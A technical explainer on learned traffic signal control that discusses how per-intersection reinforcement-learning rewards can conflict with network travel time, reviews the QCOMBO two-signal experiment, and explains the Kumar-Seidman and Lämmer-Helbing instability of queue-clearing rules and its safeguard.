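# Local rewards and network-wide goals in learned traffic signal control

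## Traffic signals, local rewards and the network objective

Traffic signal control means deciding which streams of vehicles may cross an intersection, and for how long. Cities first installed signals to keep crossing vehicles and pedestrians safely apart. As traffic grew, engineers realised that equally safe timings could differ in efficiency. *Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies* (Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues, 2003) traces the search for an optimal timing to this realisation.

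Many signals still repeat a fixed schedule. Others belong to adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timings using detectors in the road. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also trained signals by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Usually each intersection has its own learner, and the score covers only the traffic at that intersection. The network operator, however, cares about whole journeys, which pass through many intersections. Whether good scores at every intersection produce good journeys depends on what goes into the score, how heavy the traffic is and how much room there is on the roads between the signals.

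### Phases, links and queues

A movement is one permitted path through an intersection, such as straight on from south to north, or a left turn. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and so get a green light at the same time. The standard crossroads in *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) has twelve incoming lanes, and the controller picks among eight phases, one of which lets left-turning traffic from the north and south go together. Changing phase requires a yellow and all-red interval, which *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) puts at three to six seconds, so a controller that switches too often wastes much of the intersection's capacity.

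A link is a stretch of road between two intersections. The turning ratio is the share of vehicles leaving one link that enter a given next link. Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue discharges during green. The State of Oregon's manual for traffic analysts describes it as the hourly flow a group of lanes could carry if the light were always green. Papageorgiou and colleagues add the condition that the links downstream must be clear.

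These quantities give a simple account of how queues change, which Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out as follows:

queue at the next step = queue now − departures + arrivals

During green, the number of departures is the smaller of the number of vehicles the saturation flow allows through and the number waiting. During red, it is zero. Arrivals on an internal link are the departures from upstream signals, split according to the turning ratios. For example, a lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour releases at most ten vehicles in 20 seconds of green, and they join another queue unless their road leads out of the network.

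The basic form of this model gives every link unlimited room, but real links fill up. Spillback occurs when a queue fills its link and blocks the intersection upstream, so that drivers there have a green light but cannot move. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) calls this "de facto red" and warns that simple timing changes at the blocked intersection are unlikely to help, because the cause is at the next intersection downstream. The blocked vehicles then fill their own link, which wastes green time further upstream. If the full links form a loop, each blocked by the next, the result is gridlock, in which almost nothing moves. Papageorgiou and colleagues stress that a local and temporary excess of demand can be enough to start this process.

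### How a signal learns

A reinforcement-learning signal, or agent, repeats a short cycle. It observes the traffic, typically the queue on each incoming lane and the phase now showing. It chooses an action, most often the next phase. Some seconds later it receives a reward, a single number computed from what happened. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

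return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that this horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) decisions. With γ at 0.99 and a decision every five seconds, the horizon is a little over eight minutes.

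Trial and error on real streets would cause traffic jams, so agents train in simulators that move each vehicle individually. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several intersections and found that 25 used the free simulator SUMO and 10 used CityFlow, which its developers built for this line of research. Most of what researchers know about learned signals therefore comes from simulations.

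One agent could in principle run every signal in a city, but it would have too many combinations of phases to choose from. With eight phases at each of 196 intersections, the size of the largest network in the CoordLight experiments, there are about 10¹⁷⁷ joint actions. The usual solution is to assign one agent to each intersection. In the simplest arrangement, the agents are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own observations and reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. They may all run copies of the same neural network and still be independent in this sense, since each copy responds to its own intersection.

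### Why travel time is hard to use as a reward

The network objective is what the operator wants from the whole network, usually low average travel time or high throughput. The two are closely related, as a short derivation by Papageorgiou and colleagues makes clear. Divide the day into intervals of length T and let N(k) be the number of vehicles in the network at the start of interval k. The total time that everyone spends in the network is T times the sum of all the N(k). Vehicles do not vanish, so

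N(k+1) = N(k) + T × (rate of entry − rate of exit)

If the signals don't affect how many people set out, they can control only the rate of exit. Substituting the second expression into the first shows that minimising total time is the same as maximising exits, with earlier exits counting for more. A vehicle that exits one interval sooner saves exactly T. Moving a vehicle from one link to another doesn't change N, and saves time only if it makes some vehicle exit sooner.

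Travel time has several drawbacks as a reward for a single intersection. It is known only when a trip ends, and Wei and colleagues point out that by then several intersections have each taken several actions that affected it. It also depends on things no signal controls, such as how fast vehicles can travel on an empty road. Rezaali and colleagues similarly note that travel time cannot be observed when the agent chooses an action and is hard to attribute to any one action afterwards. There is also no obvious alternative. *Back to Basics* (2021) contrasts traffic signals with Tetris or chess, where the points or the win provide a ready-made reward.

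Researchers therefore use a local reward, a training signal computed only from traffic at the agent's own intersection. The most common is minus the queue length, the number of vehicles waiting on the incoming lanes. About a dozen of the 44 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used only queue length. Definitions of "waiting" vary, and one in use is a speed below 0.1 metres per second. Another measure is waiting time, which is how long vehicles have stood still. Some researchers reset it to zero whenever the vehicle moves, and others add it up from when the vehicle entered the network.

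Delay is actual travel time minus the time the same distance would take on an empty road. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses SUMO's "time loss" as a proxy for delay and sums it over all vehicles approaching the intersection. Delay works best in moderate traffic. Where queues keep growing, measured delay depends on how long data are collected, so the United States Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) considers it a poor measure to optimise. Pressure is the queue waiting for a movement minus the queue on the links that movement feeds. It is the only one of these four measures that includes conditions beyond the intersection. Many published rewards combine several such measures with speed, throughput or a penalty for changing phase.

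Wei and colleagues remark that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time. This is roughly true for the sum of all queues in a network, because most of the travel time a signal can save is time vehicles spend standing. It does not follow that each agent should minimise its own queue. Even when the local rewards add up to nearly the network objective, each agent can have reason to improve its own reward at the expense of the others.

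### A local gain that is a network loss

Here, an agent's choice of one action over another is misaligned if it raises the agent's own expected return but lowers the network's, with the traffic state and the other agents' policies held fixed. The externality is the action's effect on others that the agent's own reward does not include. A harmful externality does not by itself make a choice misaligned, because the agent's own gain may be larger than the harm. For example, a phase that clears ten vehicles at one intersection and holds up four elsewhere is still a net benefit to the network.

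Take two signals, A and B, each rewarded with minus its incoming queue. B already has a standing queue that it cannot clear in one green. A can give green to ten vehicles bound for B, or to eight vehicles on a side road that leads straight out of the network. Once the vehicles have reached the next queue or the exit, the changes in reward are these:

| A's choice | Signal A | Signal B | Both together |
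|---|---|---|---|
| Release ten vehicles towards B | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Release eight vehicles out of the network | +8 | 0 | +8 |

The ten vehicles have moved from one queue to another, and the network gains only when vehicles leave it. That choice still earns A the highest reward. It gives A two more in reward but gives up a network gain of eight, which meets the definition.

The conflict depends on B's queue. If B had green time to spare, the ten vehicles would pass straight through and the −10 would last only a few seconds, so what was good for A would also be good for the network. The same reward can therefore be harmful at rush hour but harmless at quieter times. If the link between A and B is nearly full, the ten vehicles may spill back and block A. Part of the harm then reduces A's return, and an agent with a long enough horizon could learn to avoid it, but A's return never reflects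 the harm to drivers on B's other approaches.

A small change to the reward reverses A's ranking. In CoordLight, Zhang and colleagues penalise queues on an agent's outgoing lanes, which are its neighbours' incoming lanes, as well as queues on its own incoming lanes. Under that rule, A's reward for the ten vehicles is 0, while its reward for the eight is still 8. The correction only accounts for queues one intersection downstream.

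### Three faults that look alike

Learned signals can produce long journeys because local rewards are misaligned with the network objective, because the reward is a poor measure even of the agent's own intersection, or because the learning never converges. These problems look similar but need different remedies.

The fault in the ten-vehicle example is that the reward leaves out the neighbours. In *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*, Braun (2026) acknowledges this problem. Braun's agents earn reward for moving vehicles through and off the incoming lanes and lose it for braking and queues. Braun calls this reward a surrogate with no guarantee for the network, since discharge can push vehicles into a congested area downstream. Even so, on simulated six-by-six grids, a size absent from training, the learned signals got a larger share of vehicles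 to their destinations than max-pressure control, a hand-written rule that serves the phase with the most pressure. The difference was between 3.5 and 10.6 percentage points. However, the learned signals could change their decisions every five seconds and the rule only every ten, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning from that of more frequent decisions.

A reward can also be a poor measure of performance at its own intersection. Wei and colleagues warn that a weighted combination of queue, delay and other measures is not guaranteed to track travel time, and that small changes in the weights can change the results dramatically. Under Braun's formula, a vehicle has to stand still for 100 decisions, or more than eight minutes, before the queue penalty equals the reward for discharging one vehicle. That ratio may work well enough in practice, but it comes from hand-set weights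 and not from any account of drivers' time. A subtler problem arises if a reward counts all the delay a vehicle has accumulated on its trip, because traffic on the main road then arrives with a large total from earlier signals and outweighs the side streets. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation of seven intersections in Atlanta, leaves out earlier delay for this reason, which makes the reward both more local and more accurate.

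The remaining problem is in the learning process. Each independent learner treats the others as part of its environment, which Rezaali and colleagues call non-stationary because the others are learning too. What an agent has learned about the traffic coming from its neighbour may be wrong once the neighbour changes its policy. Training can then fail to converge, or converge on poor policies, even if every reward is well chosen. *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (2025) isolates this problem by studying three junctions whose agents share one cost function while each sets only its own phase durations. No agent there can gain at the network's expense, but it still has to be shown that their separate adjustments lead to a good result.

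*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) describes an example on a network of 196 intersections. Its agents learn from advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. Agents learned well when they used their own advantage or those of intersections one or two steps away. When every agent used the whole team's advantage, performance collapsed. Selfish incentives cannot explain the collapse, because the team's advantage counted every intersection. The more likely problem is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. This is very hard when 195 other traffic signals affect the same number.

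Simulating a single intersection helps tell these faults apart. There are no neighbouring intersections to congest and no other agents learning at the same time, so if rewards are high and journeys are slow, the reward itself is a bad measure. If the same agents do well alone but badly together, rewards that stay high while the network slows point to externalities, whereas rewards that fluctuate and differ between training runs point to the learning. Experiments seldom separate the causes so clearly. When Braun removed signals from half or three quarters of the intersections on the grid, the learned policy fell behind max-pressure control, but the agents' unfamiliarity with such a network explains this at least as well as their reward does.

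## A learned signal that overloads the next intersection

Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating Independent and Centralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Network Optimization*, simulated two neighbouring signals whose goals conflict much as in the ten-vehicle example. This early experiment demonstrates the conflict unusually clearly because the network is tiny and they logged which phases each trained signal chose. It also shows how hard it is to distinguish a signal that gains at its neighbour's expense from one that has learned badly.

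### One main road and two side streets

A main road runs east to west and crosses two side streets, with a signal at each crossing. The link between the signals is 400 metres long and has one lane in each direction. Vehicles only go straight, so each signal has two phases, one for the main road and one for the side street. At each decision, the signal keeps the current phase or switches. About 700 vehicles an hour use the main road, 10 use the left side street and 600 use the right one.

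Each signal's local reward goes down with longer queues, waits and delays on its incoming lanes, with sudden braking, and with every phase change. It goes up with the number of vehicles that pass. At the left signal, a vehicle arrives about every five seconds on the main road and about every six minutes on the side street. Stopping main-road traffic requires two phase changes and creates a new queue, usually to release a single vehicle. The left signal therefore maximizes its own reward by keeping the main road green almost all the time, with a short break when a vehicle arrives on the side street.

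Zhang (2019), a master's thesis on the same experiment and with the same title, explains why this policy is bad for the network. The policy sends an unbroken stream of traffic to the right signal, which already has to serve a busy side street. The left signal would help the network more by occasionally stopping traffic on the main road, although this would reduce its own reward somewhat.

Any benefit from holding traffic back has to come from timing, because the right signal must eventually serve the same number of vehicles. Vehicles that leave the left signal as a group can reach the right one while its main-road light is green, and the right signal can serve its side street in the gaps between groups. Holding traffic back can also prevent spillback if the link is nearly full. The link has room for about 57 eastbound vehicles, at seven metres per stationary vehicle. Westbound drivers gain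 nothing from a red light at the left signal, because they are about to leave the network.

### What the trained signals did

Zhang, Yang and Zha trained six methods five times each in the SUMO simulator. Two of the methods use only local rewards. In independent Q-learning, each signal estimates the return from each of its actions and takes the action with the higher estimate. In the independent actor-critic, each signal adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Three other methods use one reward for the whole network, a weighted sum of the local rewards. COMA estimates how much each signal's action contributed to the shared result, while VDN and QMIX split an estimate of the network's return into a part for each signal. QCOMBO, which Zhang, Yang and Zha developed, uses both kinds of reward.

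The table shows the averages at the end of training, with standard deviations in brackets. The balanced network has a two-by-two grid of signals and 700 vehicles an hour on every road.

| Method | Reward | Queue, two signals | Queue, balanced network | Delay, two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | Local and network | 1.12 (0.96) | 1.80 (0.05) | 2.08 (0.11) |
| COMA | Network | 7.72 (8.53) | 2.10 (0.30) | 2.19 (1.25) |
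| VDN | Network | 10.29 (15.08) | 38.12 (29.13) | 2.91 (0.47) |
| QMIX | Network | 16.91 (19.11) | 25.10 (32.10) | 2.82 (0.12) |
| Independent Q-learning | Local | 29.78 (22.97) | 23.92 (24.98) | 2.37 (0.95) |
| Independent actor-critic | Local | 34.37 (33.20) | 41.89 (1.71) | 2.27 (1.14) |
| Random choice | None | 25.15 (7.77) | 26.57 (0.00) | 2.81 (0.49) |
| Fixed plan | None | 27.59 (4.51) | 36.14 (0.00) | 2.83 (0.02) |

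With independent Q-learning, the left signal kept the main road green for long stretches, as expected from its local reward. Under COMA and QCOMBO, it stopped main-road traffic periodically, but not often. VDN gave the side street at the left intersection more green than necessary, and QMIX gave that street a green light more often than the main road.

The independent actor-critic is harder to explain this way. It had the same local reward as independent Q-learning, but its left signal divided the time almost equally between the two phases, so a local reward evidently did not guarantee greedy behaviour. Its average queue was even longer than that of independent Q-learning.

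The fixed plan is a weak baseline. It changes phase every 30 seconds, so at the left signal it gives half the green time to a street with 10 vehicles an hour. Independent Q-learning did no better than this plan or random switching.

### How QCOMBO links local and network estimates

QCOMBO starts with independent Q-learning. Signal n has an estimate Qₙ of its own discounted return, based on the traffic it observes and the action it takes. Training moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

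Another estimate, Q, takes as input the traffic and action at every signal and is trained to fit the network reward. It predicts that reward only for the case where each signal keeps following its own Qₙ, which avoids a search through all the joint actions.

The consistency loss then compares the two kinds of estimate:

consistency loss = ½ × (Q − Σ kₙQₙ)²

Here kₙ is the weight of signal n in the network reward. The weights come from PageRank, an algorithm that gives better-connected intersections more importance. Training minimises the sum of the local prediction error, the network prediction error and λ times the consistency loss. When λ is zero, the method is independent Q-learning.

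Suppose both weights are ½. The left signal's estimate for keeping the main road green is −4 and the right signal's estimate for its current action is −10, so the weighted sum is −7. If the network estimate for this pair of actions is −9, training lowers both local estimates. Now suppose the left signal holds traffic back, with an estimate of −5 for that action, while the right signal's action and estimate stay the same. The weighted sum is −7.5, but the network estimate is −6, so training raises both local estimates. After enough of these corrections, the left signal's estimate for holding traffic back can become higher than its estimate for keeping the main road green.

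The consistency loss does not always increase when a signal does well at the network's expense, although Zhang, Yang and Zha write that it does. The network reward is a weighted sum of the local rewards, so if the left signal correctly predicts a high return and the right signal correctly predicts a low one, the weighted sum of their predictions equals the network's return and the loss is zero. The correction arises because the right signal's estimate cannot account for the traffic the left signal is about to release. It works only if the left signal sometimes tries both actions. It also adjusts both signals' estimates according to their weights, whichever signal caused the gap.

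The consistency loss also steadies learning by keeping the local estimates close to a common reference, as the QCOMBO paper notes. QCOMBO's short queues could therefore come from better incentives, steadier learning or both.

### Exploitation or poor learning

Independent Q-learning also did badly in the balanced network, which has no quiet side street for a signal to neglect. Its average queue was 23.92, compared with 1.80 for QCOMBO. Zhang concludes that signals need to learn from the network reward even in a symmetric setting. But VDN and QMIX learned from the network reward, and their queues were longer than those of independent Q-learning.

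In the balanced network, the average waiting time was 192 for independent Q-learning, with a standard deviation of 271, compared with 2.5 for random switching. The measure resets whenever a vehicle moves, so in some runs vehicles must have stood still for a very long time, probably because a signal got stuck on one phase. With equal traffic on both roads, getting stuck lowers a signal's own reward as well as the network's, so this looks like a failure to learn rather than a signal raising its own reward at the network's expense.

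Two other results support this. Adding a memory of past observations to the neural networks improved every method except QMIX in the balanced network, although the rewards stayed the same. QCOMBO signals trained on the four-signal grid also sometimes received higher rewards on a 36-signal grid, without further training, than signals trained on that larger grid. Both sets had the same kind of reward, so the difference must come from how well they had learned.

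Training was short. Training and evaluation together took 12,000 simulation steps, which left each signal roughly 1,100 training decisions. The paper's settings list a step as a tenth of a second, which would make the whole run 20 minutes of traffic, but its five-second decision interval implies one-second steps and a run of three hours and 20 minutes. The signals also explored heavily. The share of random actions started at 90% and was multiplied by 0.995 each training cycle. If each 400-step training period was one cycle, the share was still about 84% at the end. Each signal would then have learned alongside a neighbour that acted mostly at random, which would have prepared it poorly for one that follows a learned policy.

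The variation between runs makes the averages hard to interpret. For the two-signal network, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in queue between independent Q-learning and QCOMBO runs from about zero to 57 vehicles. QCOMBO was probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The three-page version that Zhang, Yang and Zha (2020) published at a conference on autonomous agents shows the results as a heat map without the standard deviations, so its readers cannot see this uncertainty.

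On the delay measure, the gap is much smaller, at 2.37 for independent Q-learning and 2.08 for QCOMBO. This is weaker evidence against the exploitation explanation than it seems, because the measure distinguishes poorly between light and heavy congestion. Each lane's delay is one minus the ratio of average speed to the speed limit, so a lane with one stationary vehicle scores the same as a lane with 30 stationary vehicles. The simulation's speed limit is also 35 metres per second (126 kilometres an hour), while vehicles accelerate at only one metre per second squared. A vehicle starting from rest would average about 14 metres per second over the 400-metre link, giving a delay of 0.6 even on an empty road.

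A greedy left signal also probably couldn't do so much damage by itself. If it never stops the main road, the right signal operates like an isolated intersection. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, the right signal needs green for the main road 39% of the time and for the side street 33%, which leaves more than a quarter for changing phases. A well-trained signal could keep up with that traffic. The simulated vehicles accelerate slowly, which may reduce the saturation flow too much for the right signal to keep up. In that case, holding traffic at the left signal would mostly move the queue upstream.

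The phase log is good evidence that the left signal learned a greedy policy. The queue figures do not show how much that policy lengthened queues, and poor learning, perhaps at the right signal as well, probably explains much of the gap. Queues are reported only for the network as a whole. Separate figures for the two signals would have helped, since a greedy policy at the left signal should produce a short queue there and a long one at the right signal.

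### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would change only the reward. The right signal could follow a sensible fixed plan while the left one learns, in one run from its local reward and in another from the sum of both signals' rewards. The left signal would have no other learner to adapt to, so once training levelled off, any difference in the network's performance between the runs would come from the reward. Repeating both runs with both signals learning would show how much simultaneous learning affects the result. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* uses a similar design on its network of 196 intersections.

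Two signals have only four joint actions, so a single learner could also control both, which would give an estimate of the best achievable result. The researchers should record each signal's own return. They could then freeze the right signal's learned policy and retrain the left one on its local reward. If the left signal's return rose substantially, the original training had not found the best policy for that reward, and the local reward alone could not explain the original result. Repeating the tests with equal flows on the side streets would provide a control. All of these tests would need many more than five runs.

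Later experiments bear on this question but don't settle it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used SUMO to simulate two signals 300 metres apart at several levels of spillback. Their method trains one neural network for both signals. It updates all the connections during spillback, but at other times only those that link each signal's own traffic to its action. At the highest level of spillback, its reward after 600 training episodes was about −18,000, compared with −21,000 for independent Q-learning. The gap is modest, the paper doesn't report variation between runs, and the method changes both how the signals learn and what they take into account.

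The same paper offers a proof that independent learning is as good as central control when there is no spillback. The proof assumes that traffic at one signal has no effect on traffic at the next. This assumption excludes the conflict in the 2019 experiment, where every eastbound vehicle that the left signal releases arrives at the right one, however much room the link has.

In a 2026 study of a corridor with several signals, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues found that coordinated signals generally did better than independent ones. For example, a green wave, a timing plan that lets vehicles meet one green light after another, outperformed agents that each managed a signal alone. The learning algorithm also mattered. Multi-agent versions of Q-learning did not handle the number of possible actions well, while an actor-critic method consistently performed best among the standard learned methods.

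## Two intersections that are stable alone and unstable together

Zhang, Yang and Zha's experiment doesn't show how much of the congestion came from the signals' rewards and how much from poor training. Signals that follow a fixed rule don't learn, so poor training can't explain their congestion. Kumar and Seidman (1990), in *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems*, studied such rules in factories where each machine has to switch between several types of part. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, applied the result to traffic lights. A rule that works very well at one intersection can make queues grow without limit when two intersections using it feed each other, even though both have enough green time for the average demand.

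The rule is a clearing policy, which means that the signal serves one queue until it is empty and then switches to another.

### Clearing queues at one intersection

Suppose two conflicting streams arrive at constant rates q₁ and q₂ and discharge at saturation flows S₁ and S₂. Lämmer (2010), in *Stabilitätsprobleme voll-verkehrsabhängiger Lichtsignalsteuerungen*, a study of instability in fully traffic-responsive signals, ignores the time lost in changing phase and calculates what happens over a full cycle. While the signal clears one queue, the other grows, and by the end of the cycle the original queue has changed by this factor:

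growth per cycle = q₁/(S₁ − q₁) × q₂/(S₂ − q₂)

For example, if each stream has 800 vehicles an hour and a saturation flow of 2,000, a queue of 15 vehicles shrinks to about seven in 75 seconds. The factor is below one whenever q₁/S₁ + q₂/S₂ is below one, that is, when the two streams together need less than all of the green time. No fixed plan can handle more traffic than that. If changing phase takes time, the queues settle into a short repeating cycle instead of vanishing.

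### One cycle with two intersections

Lämmer's network has two intersections, West and East, on a two-way road. Eastbound vehicles go straight through West on two lanes, then leave the network by turning left at East from a single lane. Westbound vehicles do the reverse, going straight through East and turning left at West. At each intersection, the vehicles entering the network conflict with those turning left to leave it.

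Each lane discharges one vehicle every 1.8 seconds, or 2,000 an hour, and 1,200 vehicles an hour enter from each side. Each signal therefore needs 30% of its time for entering traffic and 60% for turning traffic. A fixed plan that gave entering traffic 27 seconds of green and turning traffic 54 seconds in every 90 would be enough.

Now let both signals follow the clearing policy, starting with ten vehicles waiting to enter at West. The model treats traffic as a fluid, so queues can be fractions of a vehicle, and it ignores driving time between the intersections. The queues develop as follows:

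| Time (seconds) | Entering at West | Turning at East | Entering at East | Turning at West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 112 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first 13 seconds, West releases its queue on two lanes. The vehicles reach East twice as fast as its single turning lane can discharge them, so a queue of seven vehicles forms there. East gives this queue a green light and stops the traffic entering from its own side.

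From 13 to 45 seconds, West keeps its entry light green even though the queue there is gone. New arrivals pass straight through, using less than a third of the two lanes' capacity. West has no other vehicles to serve, because those that would turn left there are stuck behind the red light at East. Kumar and Seidman call this "being starved of input", a phrase Lämmer and Helbing quote. The vehicles passing through West also keep joining East's turning queue, which doesn't clear until 45 seconds. By then, 15 vehicles are waiting to enter at East.

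The same thing then happens in the other direction. East releases its 15 vehicles while West has to clear a turning queue of 11, and now East has spare green time. After 112 seconds, the entry queue at West is 22.5 vehicles, and each further cycle multiplies it by 2.25. After three cycles in total, which take less than 16 minutes, the queue is about 114 vehicles.

If S is the saturation flow of one lane and q₁ and q₂ are now the flows entering from the two sides, the factor is

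growth per cycle = q₁/(S − q₁) × q₂/(S − q₂)

This is below one only if q₁/S + q₂/S is below one. The two signals never serve their turning queues at the same time, so the shares of time the two queues need must add up to less than one. Each turning movement needs 60% of the time, so together they need 120%. With equal flows, the clearing policy can handle up to 1,000 vehicles an hour from each side, and a fixed plan up to 1,333. The interaction between the signals wastes a quarter of the network's capacity.

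Either intersection would be stable by itself. If the turning traffic arrived at a steady 1,200 vehicles an hour, the queue would shrink to about 0.64 times its previous size each cycle.

Lämmer and Helbing found the same instability in a simulation with five-second phase changes. In vehicles per hour, the inflow was 1,100 from each side and the saturation flow was 1,800 per lane. The signals again held green for entry roads that had already emptied, first from 20 to 45 seconds and then from 70 to 130.

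East harms West by holding back vehicles that West has time to serve, whereas in the ten-vehicle example one signal sent its neighbour too much traffic. Penalising a signal for queues on its outgoing lanes corrected that example but would not help here, because the penalty can only lower the reward for sending traffic on. East's choice also doesn't look wasteful locally, since East is sending vehicles out of the network as fast as the turning lane allows.

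### What the instability needs

The first requirement is a loop in the flow. West's switching affects when vehicles reach East, and vice versa. Clearing policies are reliably stable only in networks without loops, and Lämmer points out that even a single two-way street forms a loop. Lämmer and Helbing complain that researchers had tested many decentralised methods only at isolated intersections or on one-way streets, where this problem cannot appear.

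Two intersections can be unstable together even without switching losses, as the worked example shows. Kumar and Seidman likewise found that, in factories, clearing policies can be unstable with no set-up time, purely because machines are starved of work. Set-up times use capacity, but a clearing policy switches less often as queues grow, so the share of time lost to switching falls.

The order of service matters more. East clears its turning queue completely, however many vehicles build up on its entry road. A fixed plan would interrupt the turning traffic, send West some vehicles sooner, and keep every queue bounded at these flows.

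The example also depends on the turning lane being a bottleneck. If turning traffic also had two lanes, vehicles would leave East as fast as West released them, and no turning queue would form. The clearing policy would then be stable at every demand that a fixed plan could handle. Even with the original lanes, queues shrink as long as fewer than 1,000 vehicles an hour enter from each side.

Kumar and Seidman's original problem differs slightly from the traffic version. *Controller design for flow networks of switched servers with setup times* (Lefeber, 2008) presents it as a single stream of parts that visits machine A, then machine B twice, then A again. One part arrives per time unit. Each machine performs one step that takes 0.3 time units and another that takes 0.6, so it is busy 90% of the time, as in Lämmer's example. Kumar and Seidman also noted that certain exact starting conditions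 can keep such a system stable, but that small disturbances may make it unstable.

### A local rule with a safeguard

Lämmer and Helbing's remedy, which they call self-control, keeps a separate controller at each intersection. Each controller combines a rule meant to minimise waiting with one that intervenes when a road has gone too long without service.

The optimisation rule compares the cost of finishing the current queue with the cost of switching now and switching back later. This comparison reduces to one number for each road, and the road with the highest number gets green:

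priority = vehicles to be served ÷ (switching penalty + remaining set-up time + green time needed)

The vehicles to be served include those that will arrive before the queue has cleared. The switching penalty is the average extra wait that an interruption would cause for vehicles on the road that now has green, and it is zero for that road itself. Suppose a road needs five seconds of set-up and its ten waiting vehicles take 20 seconds to discharge. Without the penalty, its priority is 10/25, or 0.4 vehicles per second. If ten more vehicles will arrive just as the queue clears, the priority rises to 20/45, or 0.44. A group of vehicles can therefore trigger a green light before it arrives, which sometimes produces unplanned green waves.

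By itself, this rule can leave a side street without a green light forever, even at a single intersection. In one of Lämmer's examples, a three-lane main road carries 80% of its capacity and a one-lane side street carries 10% of its own. Phase changes take no time, so a fixed plan would easily serve both roads. The main road's priority is 1.33 vehicles per second, while the side street's stays at 0.56 however long its queue grows, because one lane cannot discharge any faster.

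Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily solve this. Lämmer also considers a controller that chooses the plan with the least total waiting over the next 60 seconds. With five vehicles on the side street, serving them immediately results in 428 vehicle-seconds of waiting, while leaving them there results in 400. When a sixth vehicle arrives, the totals are 580 and 460, so the advantage of postponing service increases as the queue grows. The benefit of clearing the side street always comes after the 60 seconds that the controller considers.

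The stabilisation rule prevents this neglect. Engineers set a desired service interval T and a maximum interval Tmax. Let z be the time from the end of a road's last green to the moment when its queue could next be clear. The road joins a priority list when the number of vehicles to be served reaches this threshold:

threshold = average arrivals during T × (Tmax − z)/(Tmax − T)

With T at 120 seconds and Tmax at 180, a road with 180 vehicles an hour has a threshold of six vehicles when z is 120 seconds, three at 150 and zero at 180, so even a nearly empty road gets a green light. The signal serves the roads on the list in the order they joined. A road leaves the list when its queue is empty or when it has reached its maximum green time, which is long enough to serve the average number of vehicles that arrive during T. When the list is empty, the optimisation rule controls the signal.

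The idea comes from Kumar and Seidman, who proposed a supervisor for each machine that cuts off very long production runs and gives large backlogs priority. Lämmer and Helbing added the limit on waiting time because drivers may ignore a very long red light.

In the two-intersection network, the safeguard makes East stop serving its turning queue once too many vehicles are waiting to enter. Vehicles then reach West before its green time is wasted. In Lämmer and Helbing's simulation, the queues settled into a repeating pattern under the same flows and five-second phase changes that had caused the instability. The test was demanding because traffic needed a green light almost 92% of the time and phase changes took up the remaining ten seconds in every 120.

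Lämmer and Helbing argue that their method is stable whenever a fixed plan with cycle time T would be. They assume that vehicles can always leave on green, so their argument doesn't cover roads that fill up. Unlike max-pressure control, another local rule with a stability guarantee, their controller also needs the average arrival rate on each road.

### How well the combination works

To compare the rules, Lämmer and Helbing simulated one intersection of two main streets and two side streets, where only one of the four could have a green light at a time. The optimisation rule alone beat a fixed 120-second cycle in light traffic, but its queues became unstable once demand exceeded about 60% of capacity. The stabilisation rule alone kept queues bounded but always did worse than the fixed cycle. Combining the two rules gave the shortest queues at every level of demand they tested. When vehicles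 arrived in random groups, the combination also made queue lengths vary less.

They then simulated a nine-by-nine grid with irregular road lengths and numbers of lanes. The combination again had much shorter queues than fixed timing, until inflow reached 18,700 vehicles an hour and the first intersections ran out of capacity. But the fixed plans were a weak baseline, because they used random offsets between neighbouring signals and had no planned green waves. The grid results also don't include either rule alone. Lämmer and Helbing attribute the combination's advantage in networks to avoiding spillback, but their main model leaves out spillback, so these simulations cannot confirm that explanation.

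Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel (2019), in *Adaptive traffic signal control for real-world scenarios in agent-based transport simulations*, judged the published method unsuitable for real intersections, partly because it gave green to only one approach at a time. They added phases, separate lanes, minimum green times and a way to handle short overloads, then tested the modified method in a simulation of the German city of Cottbus with 22 signalised intersections. It reduced total delay by 35% compared with fixed timing, only slightly more than the 32% reduction from ordinary actuated signals, which extend green when vehicles are approaching.

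In a separate overload test at one intersection, Thunig and colleagues doubled demand for ten minutes, from 70% to 140% of capacity. The safeguard took over and the signal behaved like one with a fixed 60-second cycle. Their version does not check whether the road ahead is blocked, and they suggest adding such a check to help avoid gridlock.

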